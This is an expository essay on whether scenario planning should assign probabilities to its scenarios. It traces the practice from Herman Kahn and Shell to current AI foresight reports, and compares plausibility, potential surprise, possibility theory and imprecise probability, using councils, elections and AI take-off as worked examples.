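# Should Scenarios Carry Probabilities? Plausibility and Likelihood in Scenario Planning and AI Forecasting

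## Scenarios, forecasts and how the dispute began

In scenario planning, planners write several contrasting accounts of how the future might go, and an organisation tests its plans against each one. Herman Kahn, an American defence analyst, developed the modern form in the early Cold War, and the oil company Royal Dutch Shell made it famous in the 1970s. Governments now apply it to artificial intelligence. Most practitioners decline to say how likely each account is. Forecasters and decision theorists think they should say, and the two sides have argued about this for about fifty years.

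*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a report by the UK Government Office for Science, describes five futures for AI in 2030. In one, progress slows and AI disrupts less than people expected. In another, AI outperforms human experts at virtually every cognitive task, and some systems no longer do what their makers intended. The report leaves any estimate of the futures' likelihood outside the project's scope, so a minister who wanted to know which one to expect would not find an answer in it. The two sides of the dispute disagree about whether leaving out likelihoods is prudent or evasive.

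### The terms

A scenario is a coherent description of one way the future could go. A bare outline of one might be "By 2030 AI progress has slowed, firms have adopted little AI and few jobs have been lost." A scenario set, such as the minister's five, is several scenarios published together to show a range of futures.

Planners nearly always think in sets of scenarios. In *Defining scenario*, Spaniol and Rowland (2019) searched the planning literature for sentences beginning "a scenario is" or "scenarios are", kept 77 usable definitions and counted the words in them. "Possible" and "plausible" were both among the top four words, but no word for likelihood was in the top 26. This is partly because the literature they searched came mostly from the tradition that grew up around Shell, but the result fairly reflects how planners in that tradition write about scenarios.

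A forecast is a statement of how likely a defined event is, such as "there is a 20% chance that UK unemployment will exceed 8% in December 2030". The event must be defined precisely enough that someone can later check whether it happened. Older planning literature often uses the word more narrowly, to mean a single projected path for a quantity, such as oil demand over the next six years. Much of what Shell's planners wrote against forecasts is about forecasts in this narrower sense.

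The 20% in the example is a subjective probability, a degree of belief between 0 and 1 that obeys the rules of probability. Anyone who gives 0.2 to unemployment above 8% must give 0.8 to unemployment at 8% or below. A subjective probability doesn't require a long record of similar cases, so a person can assign one to a one-time event, such as unemployment exceeding 8% in December 2030.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If a weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, and rain falls on about seventy of them, the forecaster is well calibrated. A single day's weather would give almost no evidence about the forecaster's calibration.

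### Kahn's paths

The word "scenario" came from show business. Kahn worked at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force, and wrote short accounts of how hostile nations might come to use nuclear weapons. Art Kleiner, in strategy+business' *The man who saw the future*, credits the writer Leo Rosten with suggesting that these accounts be called scenarios. Hollywood had by then replaced the word with "screenplay", but Kahn reportedly liked the older term because it emphasised storytelling more than forecasting.

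For Kahn, a scenario was a hypothetical sequence of events. According to Fosbrook's archival history, *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (2017), he used scenarios to examine exactly how a situation might come about, step by step, and what each actor could do at each step to prevent it, divert it or help it along. A scenario of accidental nuclear war, one of Kahn's subjects, might run from a false radar warning through the orders that followed to the first launch, with a note at every stage of who could still have stopped it.

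Kahn put no probabilities on these paths. They were tools for planning, and Millett (2009), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?*, reports that Kahn consistently described them as hypothetical. In a 1957 RAND survey, Kahn and his colleague Irwin Mann separated two kinds of uncertainty. "Statistical" uncertainty concerns random fluctuation, and analysts can calculate with it. "Real" uncertainty comes from differences in what people assume and what they want, including how much weight they give to civilian, military, friendly or enemy lives. Kahn and Mann thought probability calculations could not deal with this second kind. By the early 1960s Kahn was recommending scenarios as one of the best available ways of muddling through.

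In 1961 Kahn left RAND and founded the Hudson Institute, a think tank whose work soon extended beyond defence. From 1964 companies could join its Futures Program for $5,000 to $25,000, and IBM and Lockheed were among those that joined in the first year. Kleiner describes Kahn's work in this period as dozens of possible forecasts, often from mainframe computers. Fosbrook, whose account is probably more reliable because it draws on the institute's own papers, found that Kahn offered stories and charts in place of heavy computing.

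### Two companies, two answers

Ian Wilson of General Electric and Pierre Wack of Shell, both corporate planners, went to Kahn in the 1960s to see whether the technique would work for business. According to Millett, both changed the scenario from an account of how events such as a crisis unfold, as Kahn had written it, to a description of alternative end states, whatever the steps that led to them. A reader of a corporate scenario might be given a 1985 oil market already controlled by producers, and ask what a new refinery would be worth there.

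Both kinds are still in use. Bishop, Hines and Collins, in *The current state of scenario development*, call the first "chain" scenarios or future histories and the second "end state" scenarios. The difference matters for probability because many paths can lead to the same end state, so the end state is at least as likely as any one path to it.

Wilson's team finished first. In 1971 it produced four scenarios for 1980 and gave each an intuitive probability, a number based on the planners' judgement rather than a statistical model. Millett says the scenarios described futures for the American consumer market, while Bradfield (2012), in *Scenario success criteria*, says they covered economic, social and political conditions in the United States and the world. Bradfield's account better fits the title of General Electric's own report. Shell's scenarios became widely known, but Bradfield remarks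 that little about General Electric's was ever made public.

Since 1965, Shell's planners had used a system that covered the next six years and assumed existing trends would continue. When they studied the longer run, they concluded that the oil industry could not keep expanding as it had and that a buyers' market would become a sellers' market. Wack, then at the French subsidiary, tried Kahn's approach on two uncertainties: whether natural gas would be plentiful or scarce, and whether France would liberalise its oil regime. Combining the possible outcomes gave four scenarios. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) judged them of little use to decision makers because they only restated uncertainties everyone already knew about.

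The next attempts looked more closely at what the oil-producing countries wanted. In September 1972 Wack and Edward Newland's team showed Shell's top management six scenarios in two families. In the A family, supply was disrupted around 1975 and prices rose steeply. In the B family, enough energy somehow became available. Millett counts two Shell futures, presumably meaning these two families. The team put no probabilities on the scenarios because Wack thought numbers would make them look like the forecasts he wanted Shell to stop relying on.

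The team did have views about likelihood. Wack describes the A family as the most likely outcome. The planners nicknamed one of the B scenarios "three miracles" because it needed three extremely unlikely things to happen together. For the first miracle, Shell's exploration staff gave each oil province a 30% chance of yielding the reserves that demand in 1985 would require, and only a very small chance to all of them at once. (With just three independent provinces, the joint chance would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or under 3%.) By 1973 the team had discarded the B family and was treating a steep price rise as certain, with only its date and size in doubt. The planners relied on judgements of likelihood to build the set of scenarios and then to prune it, but they gave Shell's managers the scenarios without probabilities.

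The price rise came that autumn. Shell's planners had warned that oil might rise from $2 a barrel to $10, and Kleiner reports that it reached $13 by 1975. The method owes much of its reputation to this episode, which is weaker evidence for the method than its fame suggests. Wack admitted that in the months after the 1972 presentations, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on them. Fosbrook finds the link between the scenarios and Shell's later success questionable, and attributes much of the legend to business publishers who had an interest in selling it.

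### How Wack's practice spread

Wilson later moved to SRI International (formerly the Stanford Research Institute), a research and consulting institute in California. There he renewed contact with Wack, stopped using probabilities and adopted Wack's approach. The two groups worked so closely that years later they argued over who had invented the method.

Wilson had put probabilities on scenarios early on, and Millett is the source for his later change of mind. Millett drew on many conversations with Wilson but gives no reason for the change. It seems to have lasted, since Millett cites a 1993 SRI report by Wilson and Thomas Mandel and a 2006 handbook by Wilson and Bill Ralston among the works in which practitioners argue against probabilities.

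Peter Schwartz, who had learned scenario planning at SRI and then at Shell in London in the early 1980s, founded the consultancy Global Business Network in 1988 (the date is Millett's) with several associates, including Napier Collyns, another Shell veteran. Schwartz's 1991 book *The Art of the Long View* became what Millett calls the bible of most practitioners. The question of probabilities had not quite gone away, even within the network, whose periodical published a piece that same year on whether they were a help or a hindrance.

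In 2007 Bishop and colleagues complained that the Shell and Global Business Network method was so dominant that most practitioners did not know it was one of more than two dozen. In its usual form, planners pick two important uncertainties and cross them in a grid to get four scenarios. The grid looks a lot like the French exercise that had disappointed Wack, although he objected to crossing *obvious* uncertainties, and a good team may find better ones.

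### Who stands where today

Most work in scenario planning still follows Wack. Writers on the Shell method have insisted for decades that scenarios are not forecasts. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005) distinguishes scenarios from projections, predictions and preferences, and an article in Harvard Business Review (2013) repeats that the practice was never really about predicting the future.

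Government foresight offices mostly agree that scenarios are not predictions. Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight office, presents the four AI scenarios in *Foresight on AI* (2026) as tools for questioning assumptions and disclaims prediction. Its British counterpart does much the same. Think tanks now take this approach too. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), from the Centre for Future Generations, offers five "plausible" futures for decisions under deep uncertainty, where people do not know, or cannot agree on, the models, probabilities or values that should guide them.

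The other side includes some scenario planners. Two of Kahn's RAND colleagues, Ted Gordon and Olaf Helmer, devised cross-impact analysis in 1966, in which experts estimate how likely each of several developments is and how much the occurrence of one would raise or lower the chances of the others. The Battelle Memorial Institute, an American research organisation, built scenario software on this idea and used it in well over a hundred projects for companies and governments. In France, Michel Godet developed a set of computer tools for scenario work, one of which estimates the probability of whole scenarios.

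Millett belongs to this camp, having joined Battelle in 1979 and run many of those projects, so much of the history above comes from an interested party. Even so, Millett answers the question in the paper's title with a qualified yes. Millett recommends using probabilities when planners have the time and budget for the analysis and the client's managers are comfortable with numbers. Otherwise, Millett says, planners may do better with Shell-style scenarios.

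People outside the scenario-planning profession ask for probabilities with fewer reservations. Forecasters want statements they can score against events, and decision theorists want weights for comparing policies. A few researchers have also begun to doubt that plausibility and likelihood are as separate as planners' terms suggest. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, 2025) reports experimental support for treating plausibility as a mixture of how likely something is and how good the knowledge behind that judgement is.

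## What a scenario's probability would measure

People who argue about whether a scenario has a probability are often talking about different things. In *The Scenario Culture*, Wheatcroft, Wynn and colleagues (2019) imagine a local authority deciding, shortly before an election, whether to build a district heating network, which pipes hot water from a central plant to many buildings. A green-minded party could win, and according to rumour it would raise taxes on greenhouse gases and subsidise renewable energy.

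A consultant could turn this into a storyline, which is one fully detailed scenario with all its specific events taken together. It would give the date of the election, the rate of the tax and the price of electricity in every month to 2040. The council may care only whether the party wins and raises the tax. Every future in which both happen belongs to the same scenario class, whatever else happens. Or the council may want to know how likely the tax rise is if the party wins. The answer would be a conditional claim of the form "if X happens, Y follows with probability p".

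### Storylines

Electricity prices will almost certainly not follow the consultant's figures month by month. Wheatcroft and colleagues think putting a probability on such a path would be difficult and arguably meaningless.

There is a mathematical reason for this. When a quantity varies continuously, intervals of values have probabilities above zero, but any single exact value has probability zero. The Center for Climate and Energy Decision Making's *Methods to Address Uncertainty in Forecasting Future Values of Key Social, Economic and Resource Variables* (2013), a workshop background note, pictures a scenario as a line through a space with one dimension for each quantity. The line has zero probability, but a region of the space, or a cone of paths leading there, can have a probability above zero. The note applies this argument to the emissions scenarios that the Intergovernmental Panel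 on Climate Change (IPCC) published in 2000 without probabilities. The developers of those scenarios gave several reasons for leaving probabilities out but, according to the note, apparently never gave this one, which it calls the only strictly correct argument.

It is correct, but it doesn't help a planner much. Every exact path has probability zero, including the one that comes true, so a zero doesn't show that a storyline is far-fetched. If the consultant rounds the prices to the nearest pound, the probability will no longer be zero, but it will still be tiny.

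Storylines also contain events that either happen or don't, such as an election win. These have ordinary probabilities, and the problem is how many of them there are. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, call the conjunction rule perhaps the simplest law of probability: two things together cannot be likelier than either one alone, because every future in which both happen is also a future in which each one happens. If a storyline has ten independent details, each with an 80% chance, the chance that the first three all come true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. The chance is about 33% for the first five and 11% for all ten.

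Real details are rarely independent. In the council's case, the tax and the subsidies would both come from the same election result. A storyline's probability is the chance of the first detail, times the chance of the second given the first, times the chance of the third given both, and so on. If the first detail has an 80% chance and each of the other nine has a 95% chance given everything before it, the storyline has about a 50% chance. So a storyline whose events follow from one another can be far more likely than one with the same number of unrelated events. It still can't be more likely than its least likely detail, and removing a detail never makes it less likely.

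People often judge a scenario more probable when details are added, although adding details cannot raise its probability. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* describes a test that Tversky and Kahneman ran with 115 professional analysts at a forecasting congress in 1982. One group rated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group rated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension. Another essay, *Burdensome Details*, reports that the second group gave systematically higher probabilities. No analyst saw both statements, so none contradicted themselves outright. Presumably the invasion gave the second group a reason for the suspension that the first group had not thought of.

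### Classes and conditional claims

The probability of a class is the sum of the probabilities of its storylines, so a class can be quite likely even when each storyline in it is close to impossible. The green party might have a 40% chance of winning and raising the tax, even if every detailed account of how it did so had less than a one-in-a-million chance of being true.

For this to work, the class needs boundaries. Wheatcroft and colleagues consider replacing exact electricity prices with "high", "medium" and "low", and point out that someone must then translate these words into numbers for a model. The council's model needs a price for every month, so the analyst picks one path to stand for "high". If the analyst also gives "high" a 30% chance, the 30% belongs to the whole class, but a reader could easily take it for the probability of the single path shown beside it in the spreadsheet.

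Morgan, in *Insights from work on expert elicitation and projections*, suggests starting from the classes instead. The analyst lists all the developments that might make the quantity of interest high and all those that might make it low, then submits the lists to repeated criticism. This directs attention to the many routes to a high price, whereas a single vivid storyline tends to make the other routes harder to imagine.

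Conditional claims are useful when a scenario's readers can affect what happens. The council can't set the wholesale price of electricity, but it may control local subsidies for solar panels. The probability that many roofs will have solar panels would then depend partly on the council's own decision, so the council needs one probability for if it pays the subsidy and another for if it doesn't. Millett goes further and treats all forecasts, especially scenarios, as conditional, because they rest on assumptions whether or not anyone writes them down.

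A conditional probability is easy to misread, though. Suppose there is a 70% chance of a tax rise if the party wins, and the party has a 10% chance of winning. The chance of a win followed by a tax rise is then 7%, but someone who knows only the 70% could put it anywhere from 0 to 70%. If the party loses, nobody can check the 70%. Event trees, which link conditional probabilities into branching sequences, also need a probability for the first branch.

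### Dividing up the future

To divide 100% among several scenarios, a planner needs a partition, meaning a list of outcomes of which exactly one must happen. The probabilities may add up to more than 100% if two outcomes can both happen, or to less if it is possible that none of them will.

Many scenario sets are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. Wheatcroft and colleagues wrote three scenarios about driverless cars. In the first, few people use the cars, accidents increase and expensive lawsuits follow. In the second, uptake is moderate and the accident rate stays about the same. In the third, the cars spread widely and accidents fall sharply. The set omits a future in which the cars spread widely and accidents increase, though such a future isn't far-fetched. The UK government's 2026 AI scenarios overlap by design, because the real future is expected to include elements of each.

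Some planners write scenarios to mark the bounds of what could happen rather than to partition the possibilities. Gary Dolphin, then outlook manager at National Grid, which ran Britain's electricity transmission network, said in 2014 that the company liked to believe its energy scenarios were equally plausible and together formed an envelope containing the true future. If the future falls somewhere between the scenarios, none of them will happen as written, so it makes no sense to give them probabilities that add up to 100%.

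A planner could redraw the boundaries of these sets and fill the gaps, but the objection from open futures is that no set can ever be made complete, because nobody has imagined some of the possible outcomes. Derbyshire, Feduzi and Runde, in *Borrowing from Keynes' A Treatise on Probability*, report that this was why Shell avoided probabilities in the 1970s and 1980s, which adds to the reason Wack gave. They think the future is open partly because of how the world is, since people are free to change their behaviour and invent things, sometimes on a whim. The IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* calls whatever an analysis omits through lack of knowledge "completeness uncertainties", and describes them as in principle impossible to quantify.

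### "None of these"

The usual reply is to add a catch-all category, "none of these", which makes the list complete by definition. Statisticians argued about this move in a discussion published in 1962, which the blog post *G.A. Barnard* (2017) revisits. The British statistician G.A. Barnard said that probabilities sum to one only if they cover every possibility, which in science means listing every hypothesis that might explain the data.

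Dennis Lindley's answer appears in an earlier post, *G.A. Barnard* (2014). Lindley would reserve a probability of ε for hypotheses nobody had yet proposed and spread the remaining 1 − ε over the known ones. Barnard retorted that ε could be anything up to 1, and that the choice of letter had "an emotional significance". (Mathematicians normally use ε for something very small.)

Each of them has a point. Suppose a planner gives three listed scenarios chances of 50%, 30% and 20%, assuming that one of them happens. If the catch-all's probability, ε, is 20%, those chances become 40%, 24% and 16%. If ε is 60%, they become 20%, 12% and 8%. The first scenario is two and a half times as likely as the third in every case, so Lindley's comparisons among the known scenarios hold. But a minister who needs to know whether the first scenario has a 40% or a 20% chance can't find out without settling ε.

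There is some evidence about how large ε should be. The Center for Climate and Energy Decision Making's note describes laboratory studies in which people gave ranges that should have missed the true value 2% of the time but missed it between 5% and 50% of the time. The note also reviews forecasts of American energy use in 2000 that analysts made between 1960 and 1980, and reports that even those with fairly wide ranges missed the actual figure. These ranges are for single quantities, so they are only a rough guide to scenario sets, but they suggest that 2% is probably too little to reserve for surprises.

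Updating ε is harder. When news arrives, the rules of probability require an estimate of how likely that news was under each entry on the list, including the catch-all, and nobody can estimate that for a future nobody has described. Suppose the catch-all starts at 10%, and something happens that had only a 2% chance across the listed scenarios. The catch-all's new probability could be anything from 0 to 85%, depending on how likely the news was under the catch-all. If the same news had a 50% chance across the listed scenarios, the catch-all could not rise above 18%.

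Fitelson and Thomason (2008) reach a similar conclusion about the history of science. They show that a person can ignore unknown theories only when certain that no unknown theory explains the evidence, or when at least one known theory makes the evidence reasonably likely. Neither condition is likely to hold when events have surprised planners, which is when they most want guidance about the catch-all.

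### Equal weights

Some planners try to stay neutral by treating all their scenarios as equally likely, which Millett lists among the traditional arguments against probabilities. This involves no probabilities if it means only that an organisation should plan for each scenario, but taken literally, it assigns every scenario a probability that depends on how the planner happened to divide up the future.

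The UK government's five AI scenarios cover three technological trajectories: progress slows in two scenarios, continues in two and takes off in one. Weighting the scenarios equally gives take-off a probability of 1/5, while weighting the trajectories equally gives it 1/3. Splitting the take-off scenario into two versions, one with mass unemployment and one without, would raise the probability of take-off under equal scenario weighting from 1/5 to 2/6, or 1/3, even though nothing about AI had changed.

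The difference could change a policy decision. Suppose a precaution costs £1 billion and would save £4 billion, but only if AI took off. It would be worth buying at a probability of 1/3, when the expected saving is about £1.3 billion, but not at 1/5, when it is £0.8 billion.

Equal weights work better where everyone would divide the outcomes in the same way, as in a tennis match, where one player or the other wins. Derbyshire and colleagues borrow an example in which a Miss Julie considers several matches. She knows the players in one match thoroughly and expects it to be very close, but she has never heard of either player in another. She might give each player a 50% chance in both matches. The example shows a separate difficulty, because the two 50% figures look identical even though they rest on very different amounts of evidence.

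### Which objections reach scenario classes

The zero probability of an exact path applies only to storylines. Added detail also mostly lowers the probability of storylines, because a class has just a few defining features. But a planner who keeps adding features will make a class less probable too.

A class of futures can have a probability even if the published set of scenarios has gaps or overlaps. Every future, including those nobody has imagined, falls under either "the party wins and raises the tax" or "anything else", so the two form a partition. In 1900 nobody could have foreseen penicillin or the transistor, but someone could still have estimated, perhaps very badly, the probability that the world's population would exceed four billion in 1980.

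For well-defined classes, the open-futures objection is therefore a doubt about how good the probability is, though that doubt can be serious. "Anything else" contains all the unimagined futures, so updating on surprising news raises the same problem as it does with the catch-all. Over a long enough period, the wording of a class may also stop making sense, as "unemployment" might in a society where few people expected to work for pay. Equal weights are as arbitrary for classes as they are for storylines.

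Derbyshire and colleagues also quote John Maynard Keynes, who wrote in 1937 that there was no scientific basis for calculating a probability for the price of copper twenty years ahead. Narrowing the question to a class of outcomes doesn't avoid this objection, since a copper price above a stated level on a stated date is about as clear as a class can be. A person can still state a subjective probability for it, but may have very little evidence for the number.

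## What plausibility means and whether it is a kind of probability

Planners who distrust probabilities usually call their scenarios plausible instead. A plausible scenario is, roughly, one that could happen and deserves attention. Urueña (2019), in *Understanding "plausibility"*, finds no consensus among researchers on what else the word means and separates two uses of the idea. Planners use it to limit which scenarios they accept and to help people anticipate futures.

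The meaning of "plausible" has practical consequences. Climate researchers, for instance, have given implausibility as a reason for retiring an emissions scenario. If "implausible" only means "improbable", planners who sort scenarios by plausibility are already judging probabilities, and a minister could fairly ask them to state those probabilities as numbers.

### Probable enough

The simplest account treats plausibility as probability above a threshold. *Hamburg Climate Futures Outlook 2021* (Stammer, Engels and colleagues, 2021), from the University of Hamburg's climate research cluster CLICCS, defines a plausible future as one with an "appreciable probability", and a merely possible future as one that could conceivably occur but has a low probability. It gives no number for "appreciable".

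They can estimate probabilities for the physical climate because scientists know a good deal about how temperature responds to greenhouse gases and how much it varies on its own. They consider society too complex to describe with probabilities, but they still judge some social futures more plausible than others, after examining ten influences on emissions that include lawsuits, protests and corporate behaviour. Their definition of plausibility therefore fits only the physical part of their assessment.

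CLICCS (2023) rates an abrupt increase in methane from the Arctic seabed as not plausible, because the IPCC had judged it a very low-probability event. But the cluster couldn't rule out that drastic changes this century in the carbon stored in permafrost are plausible, because scientists understand abrupt thawing and fires too poorly. It based this second judgement on a gap in knowledge, which suggests that its judgements of plausibility depend on more than probability.

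A threshold also makes plausibility depend on how finely a planner divides the future. Suppose the threshold is 5%. A scenario class with a 40% chance is plausible, but if the planner splits it into ten equally likely versions, each has a 4% chance and none is plausible. Nearly every detailed storyline would fall below the threshold for the same reason.

### Enough evidence, or enough agreement

Wiek, Keeler and colleagues (2013), in *Plausibility indications in future scenarios*, ask instead whether there is enough evidence to consider a scenario "occurrable". They propose a set of indications and try them out on scenarios for Phoenix, Arizona. A hypothetical scenario might have Phoenix halve its water use per person. If another desert city had already done this, planners would have good evidence that Phoenix could do it, but fairly weak evidence that it will. If a third city had doubled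 its water use, a scenario in which Phoenix does the same could be occurrable too.

Someone still has to decide how much evidence is enough. Selin's *Negotiating Plausibility* describes how researchers at Arizona State University handled this in NanoFutures, a project on the social effects of nanotechnology. They wrote short descriptions of future products, in the style of technical sales literature, and showed them to scientists and engineers. They wanted to correct technical errors first, so that nobody could avoid discussing a product's social effects by calling it impossible. The scientists often objected that nobody was doing such work yet. The facilitator then asked whether the device would work if researchers got past a particular hurdle.

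One description was of a brain chip that fed information to its user during rest. Nobody knew where memory functions in the brain, so the participants replaced the chip with a network of chips. Another was of a tattoo in magnetic ink, which the wearer could rearrange with small electromagnets. An engineer used equations for the movement of particles in magnetic fields to show that the magnets would pull the ink out of the skin. The team dropped the adjustable tattoo, and the engineer proposed a removable one using the same technology.

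In these workshops, a product counted as plausible when experts could defend it to one another. They did not need to estimate the chance that anyone would build it. The negotiation wasn't arbitrary, since physics ruled out the adjustable tattoo, but the result depends partly on who takes part. Selin expected other groups, such as policy specialists and members of the public, to apply different standards. If plausibility is simply agreement, two groups could reach opposite verdicts on the same evidence and neither would be wrong.

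The social effects are harder to vet than the devices. To ask how employers would treat workers with brain chips is to judge what is plausible in a world that is itself only more or less plausible. Nordmann, in *(Im)Plausibility2*, calls this "plausibility squared" and argues that it makes it even harder to give the word "plausible" any meaning.

### A story that feels right

Eidinow and Ramírez argue in *The Aesthetics of Story-telling as a Technology of the Plausible* that a story is plausible partly on technical grounds and partly because it feels right to people who share a culture. They draw on an earlier description of plausibility as the product of conversation. One person tells a story, another objects, and the first revises it until both accept it and can try it on a third.

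Their ancient example comes from Herodotus. When Persia invaded Greece, the oracle at Delphi told the Athenians to trust in their "wooden walls". Professional interpreters took the walls to be the Athenian fleet and predicted defeat at Salamis. The general Themistocles agreed about the fleet but predicted victory. Most Athenians preferred his reading. Eidinow and Ramírez attribute this to the Athenians' view of themselves as people who stood and fought. The Athenians fought at Salamis and won.

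The modern example is Miami Beach. According to a 2014 newspaper report, a geologist's maps showed most of it under water after a four-foot rise in sea level, yet developers kept building and land prices kept climbing. Eidinow and Ramírez suggest that a drowned city was too ugly and too remote to feel plausible. This is thin evidence, because a developer who expects to sell within five years has a reason to build even if he thinks the city will be under water by 2100. But if they are right about Miami, what feels right is a poor guide to the futures that planners should take seriously.

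### Low surprise

The economist G. L. S. Shackle worked out the most developed alternative to probability, mainly in the 1940s and 1950s. His theory measures plausibility by its opposite, "potential surprise". Derbyshire argues in *Potential surprise theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning* (2017) that Shackle's theory supplies the theoretical basis that scenario planners have lacked. Shackle himself wrote to Michael Jefferson, then Shell's chief economist, of an "essential unity" between his ideas and Shell's scenarios.

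The decision maker asks, "If this happened, and I still saw the world as I do now, how surprised would I be?" Zero surprise means the outcome seems perfectly possible, and maximum surprise means it seems impossible. The answer depends on the obstacles to the outcome.

Shackle designed this scale for what he called crucial decisions, which change the circumstances in which they are made. Derbyshire's example is Shell's decision to reduce its refining capacity before the oil crises of the 1970s. Shell couldn't make that decision a hundred times and count the successes. This is a good objection to probabilities based on frequencies, but not to subjective ones.

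Shackle's other objection does apply to subjective probabilities. If a planner has divided 100% among three outcomes and then thinks of a fourth, at least one of the three must lose some of its share. Shackle thought noticing a new possibility gave no reason to doubt the old ones. On Shackle's scale, the planner can give the fourth outcome zero surprise and leave the others unchanged.

In Shackle's approach, "none of these" can also have zero surprise, so nobody has to decide how large Lindley's ε should be. Shackle regarded a catch-all with a probability as little more than an admission that the list was incomplete. The drawback of his approach is that a planner who finds "none of these" perfectly possible still has no idea how much to spend preparing for it.

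### How possibilities combine

Possibility theory, which the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh named in the late 1970s, expresses a similar idea in numbers. Ha-Duong (2006) introduces it in *Scenarios, probability and possible futures* as a tool for analysing the far future. If surprise runs from 0 to 1, an outcome's possibility is 1 minus its surprise.

The difference from probability shows when two outcomes are combined. If A and B cannot both happen, their probabilities add:

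P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B)

The possibility of "A or B" is only the larger of the two possibilities:

Π(A or B) = max(Π(A), Π(B))

Here is how a council might use both measures for the price of electricity in 2040:

| Price in 2040 | Probability | Possibility |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 | 1 |
| Middling | 0.7 | 1 |
| High | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Low or high | 0.3 | 1 |
| Low, middling or high | 1 | 1 |

The possibility that at least one of several scenarios occurs is the largest of their individual possibilities, whereas the probabilities of mutually exclusive scenarios are added and cannot total more than 1. Ten exclusive scenarios can therefore all have a possibility of 1, but they cannot all have a probability of 0.5.

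An outcome and its opposite can also both be fully possible. Someone who knows nothing about electricity could give a possibility of 1 both to a high price and to any other price, so a possibility of 1 doesn't indicate confidence. Shackle measured belief in a claim by how surprised the believer would be if it proved false. In the table, a high price would cause a surprise of 0.4, so the council believes to degree 0.4 that the price will not be high.

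Shackle also treats sequences of events differently from probability theory. For him, the surprise of "A and then B" is the larger of the surprise of A and the surprise of B once A has happened. A storyline of ten events, each perfectly possible given the ones before, is therefore perfectly possible as a whole, however small its probability.

This rule seems to understate how surprising long storylines are, since under it a storyline of ten mildly surprising events is only mildly surprising. Spohn, in *Knightian Uncertainty Meets Ranking Theory*, reviews measures of this kind from Shackle onwards and favours ranking theory, in which degrees of disbelief add up along a sequence. If each of ten events has a disbelief of 1 given the earlier ones, the whole storyline has a disbelief of 10. Ranking theory also fully specifies how these degrees should change when new information arrives.

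### The argument that plausibility is vague probability

A forecaster might argue that plausibility is vague probability, because a judgement of plausibility that guides action must rank or weigh futures, which is what probability does.

The claim that plausibility must rank futures is mostly right. A planner who includes an oil shock in the scenario set and leaves out an alien invasion has ranked them, if only into two grades. Planners sometimes choose scenarios for other reasons. Shell's team thought the "three miracles" scenario extremely unlikely, but showed it to managers because the team judged that they would find it useful to consider. That choice doesn't show that the team thought the miracles plausible.

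Shackle disagrees with the claim that ranking and weighing belong to probability. His decision maker ranks outcomes by how surprising they would be, weighs them against gains and losses, and picks a strategy, all without probabilities. For each strategy, the decision maker looks for the gain and the loss that most seize his attention by being large and unsurprising. Shackle called these focus outcomes.

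Suppose the council thinks its heating network could save £10 million with no surprise, £30 million with a surprise of 0.4, or £50 million with a surprise of 0.9. Shackle's formula was more general, but in this example the attention each saving attracts is its amount times its possibility (one minus its surprise). The three savings score 10, 18 and 5, so the focus gain is £30 million. If the same method gives a focus loss of £20 million, the council compares this gain and loss with those for ordinary gas boilers, and chooses according to how much loss it would risk for a given gain.

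This procedure differs from probability. If there were ten separate ways to lose the £20 million, all equally surprising, the focus loss would be the same as if there were one. Similarly, if three mutually exclusive scenarios, A, B and C, seem possible and equally credible, Shackle's decision maker finds "A or B" as credible as C, while anyone who reasons with probabilities must find it more credible. So people can rank and weigh futures without using probabilities, and the argument fails logically.

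Defenders of the argument can reply that people reveal probabilities when they bet. Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and later Leonard Savage developed theories in which a person's choices reveal subjective probabilities if those choices are consistent. Suppose a planner will pay 50p for a ticket on each of ten mutually exclusive scenarios, and each ticket pays £1 if its scenario happens. The ten tickets cost £5 and at most one of them pays, so the planner is certain to lose at least £4.

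The bet shows that nobody should use degrees of possibility as prices, but not that everyone has an exact price for every scenario. A cautious planner might buy the ticket at 10p or less, sell it at 40p or more, and refuse to trade at prices in between. This planner can avoid guaranteed losses, and has in effect given the scenario a probability range of 10% to 40%.

A possibility can be read in the same way, as an upper limit on a probability. Ten fully possible scenarios can then each have a probability somewhere between 0 and 1 without contradiction. But a planner with no narrower range than that would never pay anything for a ticket or sell one for less than £1, and so would avoid a certain loss only by having no reason to trade.

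People often have to be more precise when they make decisions. If the council pays £1 million for complete protection against a £10 million loss, it is acting as though the loss has at least a 10% chance, assuming it values every pound equally and has no other reason to pay. Planners can leave plausibility vague if they only want to widen a discussion, but if they use it to divide up a budget, they are acting on something close to rough probabilities, even if they don't call them that.

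Glette-Iversen, Aven and Flage (2022), in *The concept of plausibility in a risk analysis context*, hold a qualified version of the same view. They review the literature and conclude that plausibility combines how likely something is with a judgement of the knowledge behind that estimate. They recommend stating the two separately, with an imprecise probability for the likelihood. A planner might write "5% to 40%, on weak evidence". A minister would learn more from this than from "plausible", and the format also distinguishes the tennis match Miss Julie has studied from the one between two players she doesn't know.

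### Two hard cases

A particular baker winning a lottery with ten million tickets is a coherent but very unlikely future. If plausibility is probability above a threshold, the win is implausible. So is a win by any other ticket, although one of them must win. By the standard of evidence, the win is occurrable, since people do win lotteries. It also makes a good story. On Shackle's measure, the win must be fully possible. One ticket must win, so at least one ticket's win has a possibility of 1, and because the tickets are alike, every ticket's win does.

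The baker's win is unlikely because it has so many rivals, while the adjustable tattoo is unlikely because of physical obstacles. Someone could give both the same tiny probability, but only the tattoo would be very surprising on Shackle's scale, so the scale captures a difference that a single probability leaves out. Most scenario storylines are probably more like the baker's win, which is a reason for planners to keep them as examples of a class.

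Shackle's theory fits less well with how people respond to added detail. Extra details can't make a story more probable, and on Shackle's scale they can't make it less surprising either. A Russian invasion of Poland together with a diplomatic break is at least as surprising as the break alone. Derbyshire nonetheless suggests that the conjunction fallacy supports Shackle, because extra details make a story more plausible while making it less probable. The accounts that treat a plausible scenario as a good story explain the forecasting analysts' answers better than Shackle's theory does.

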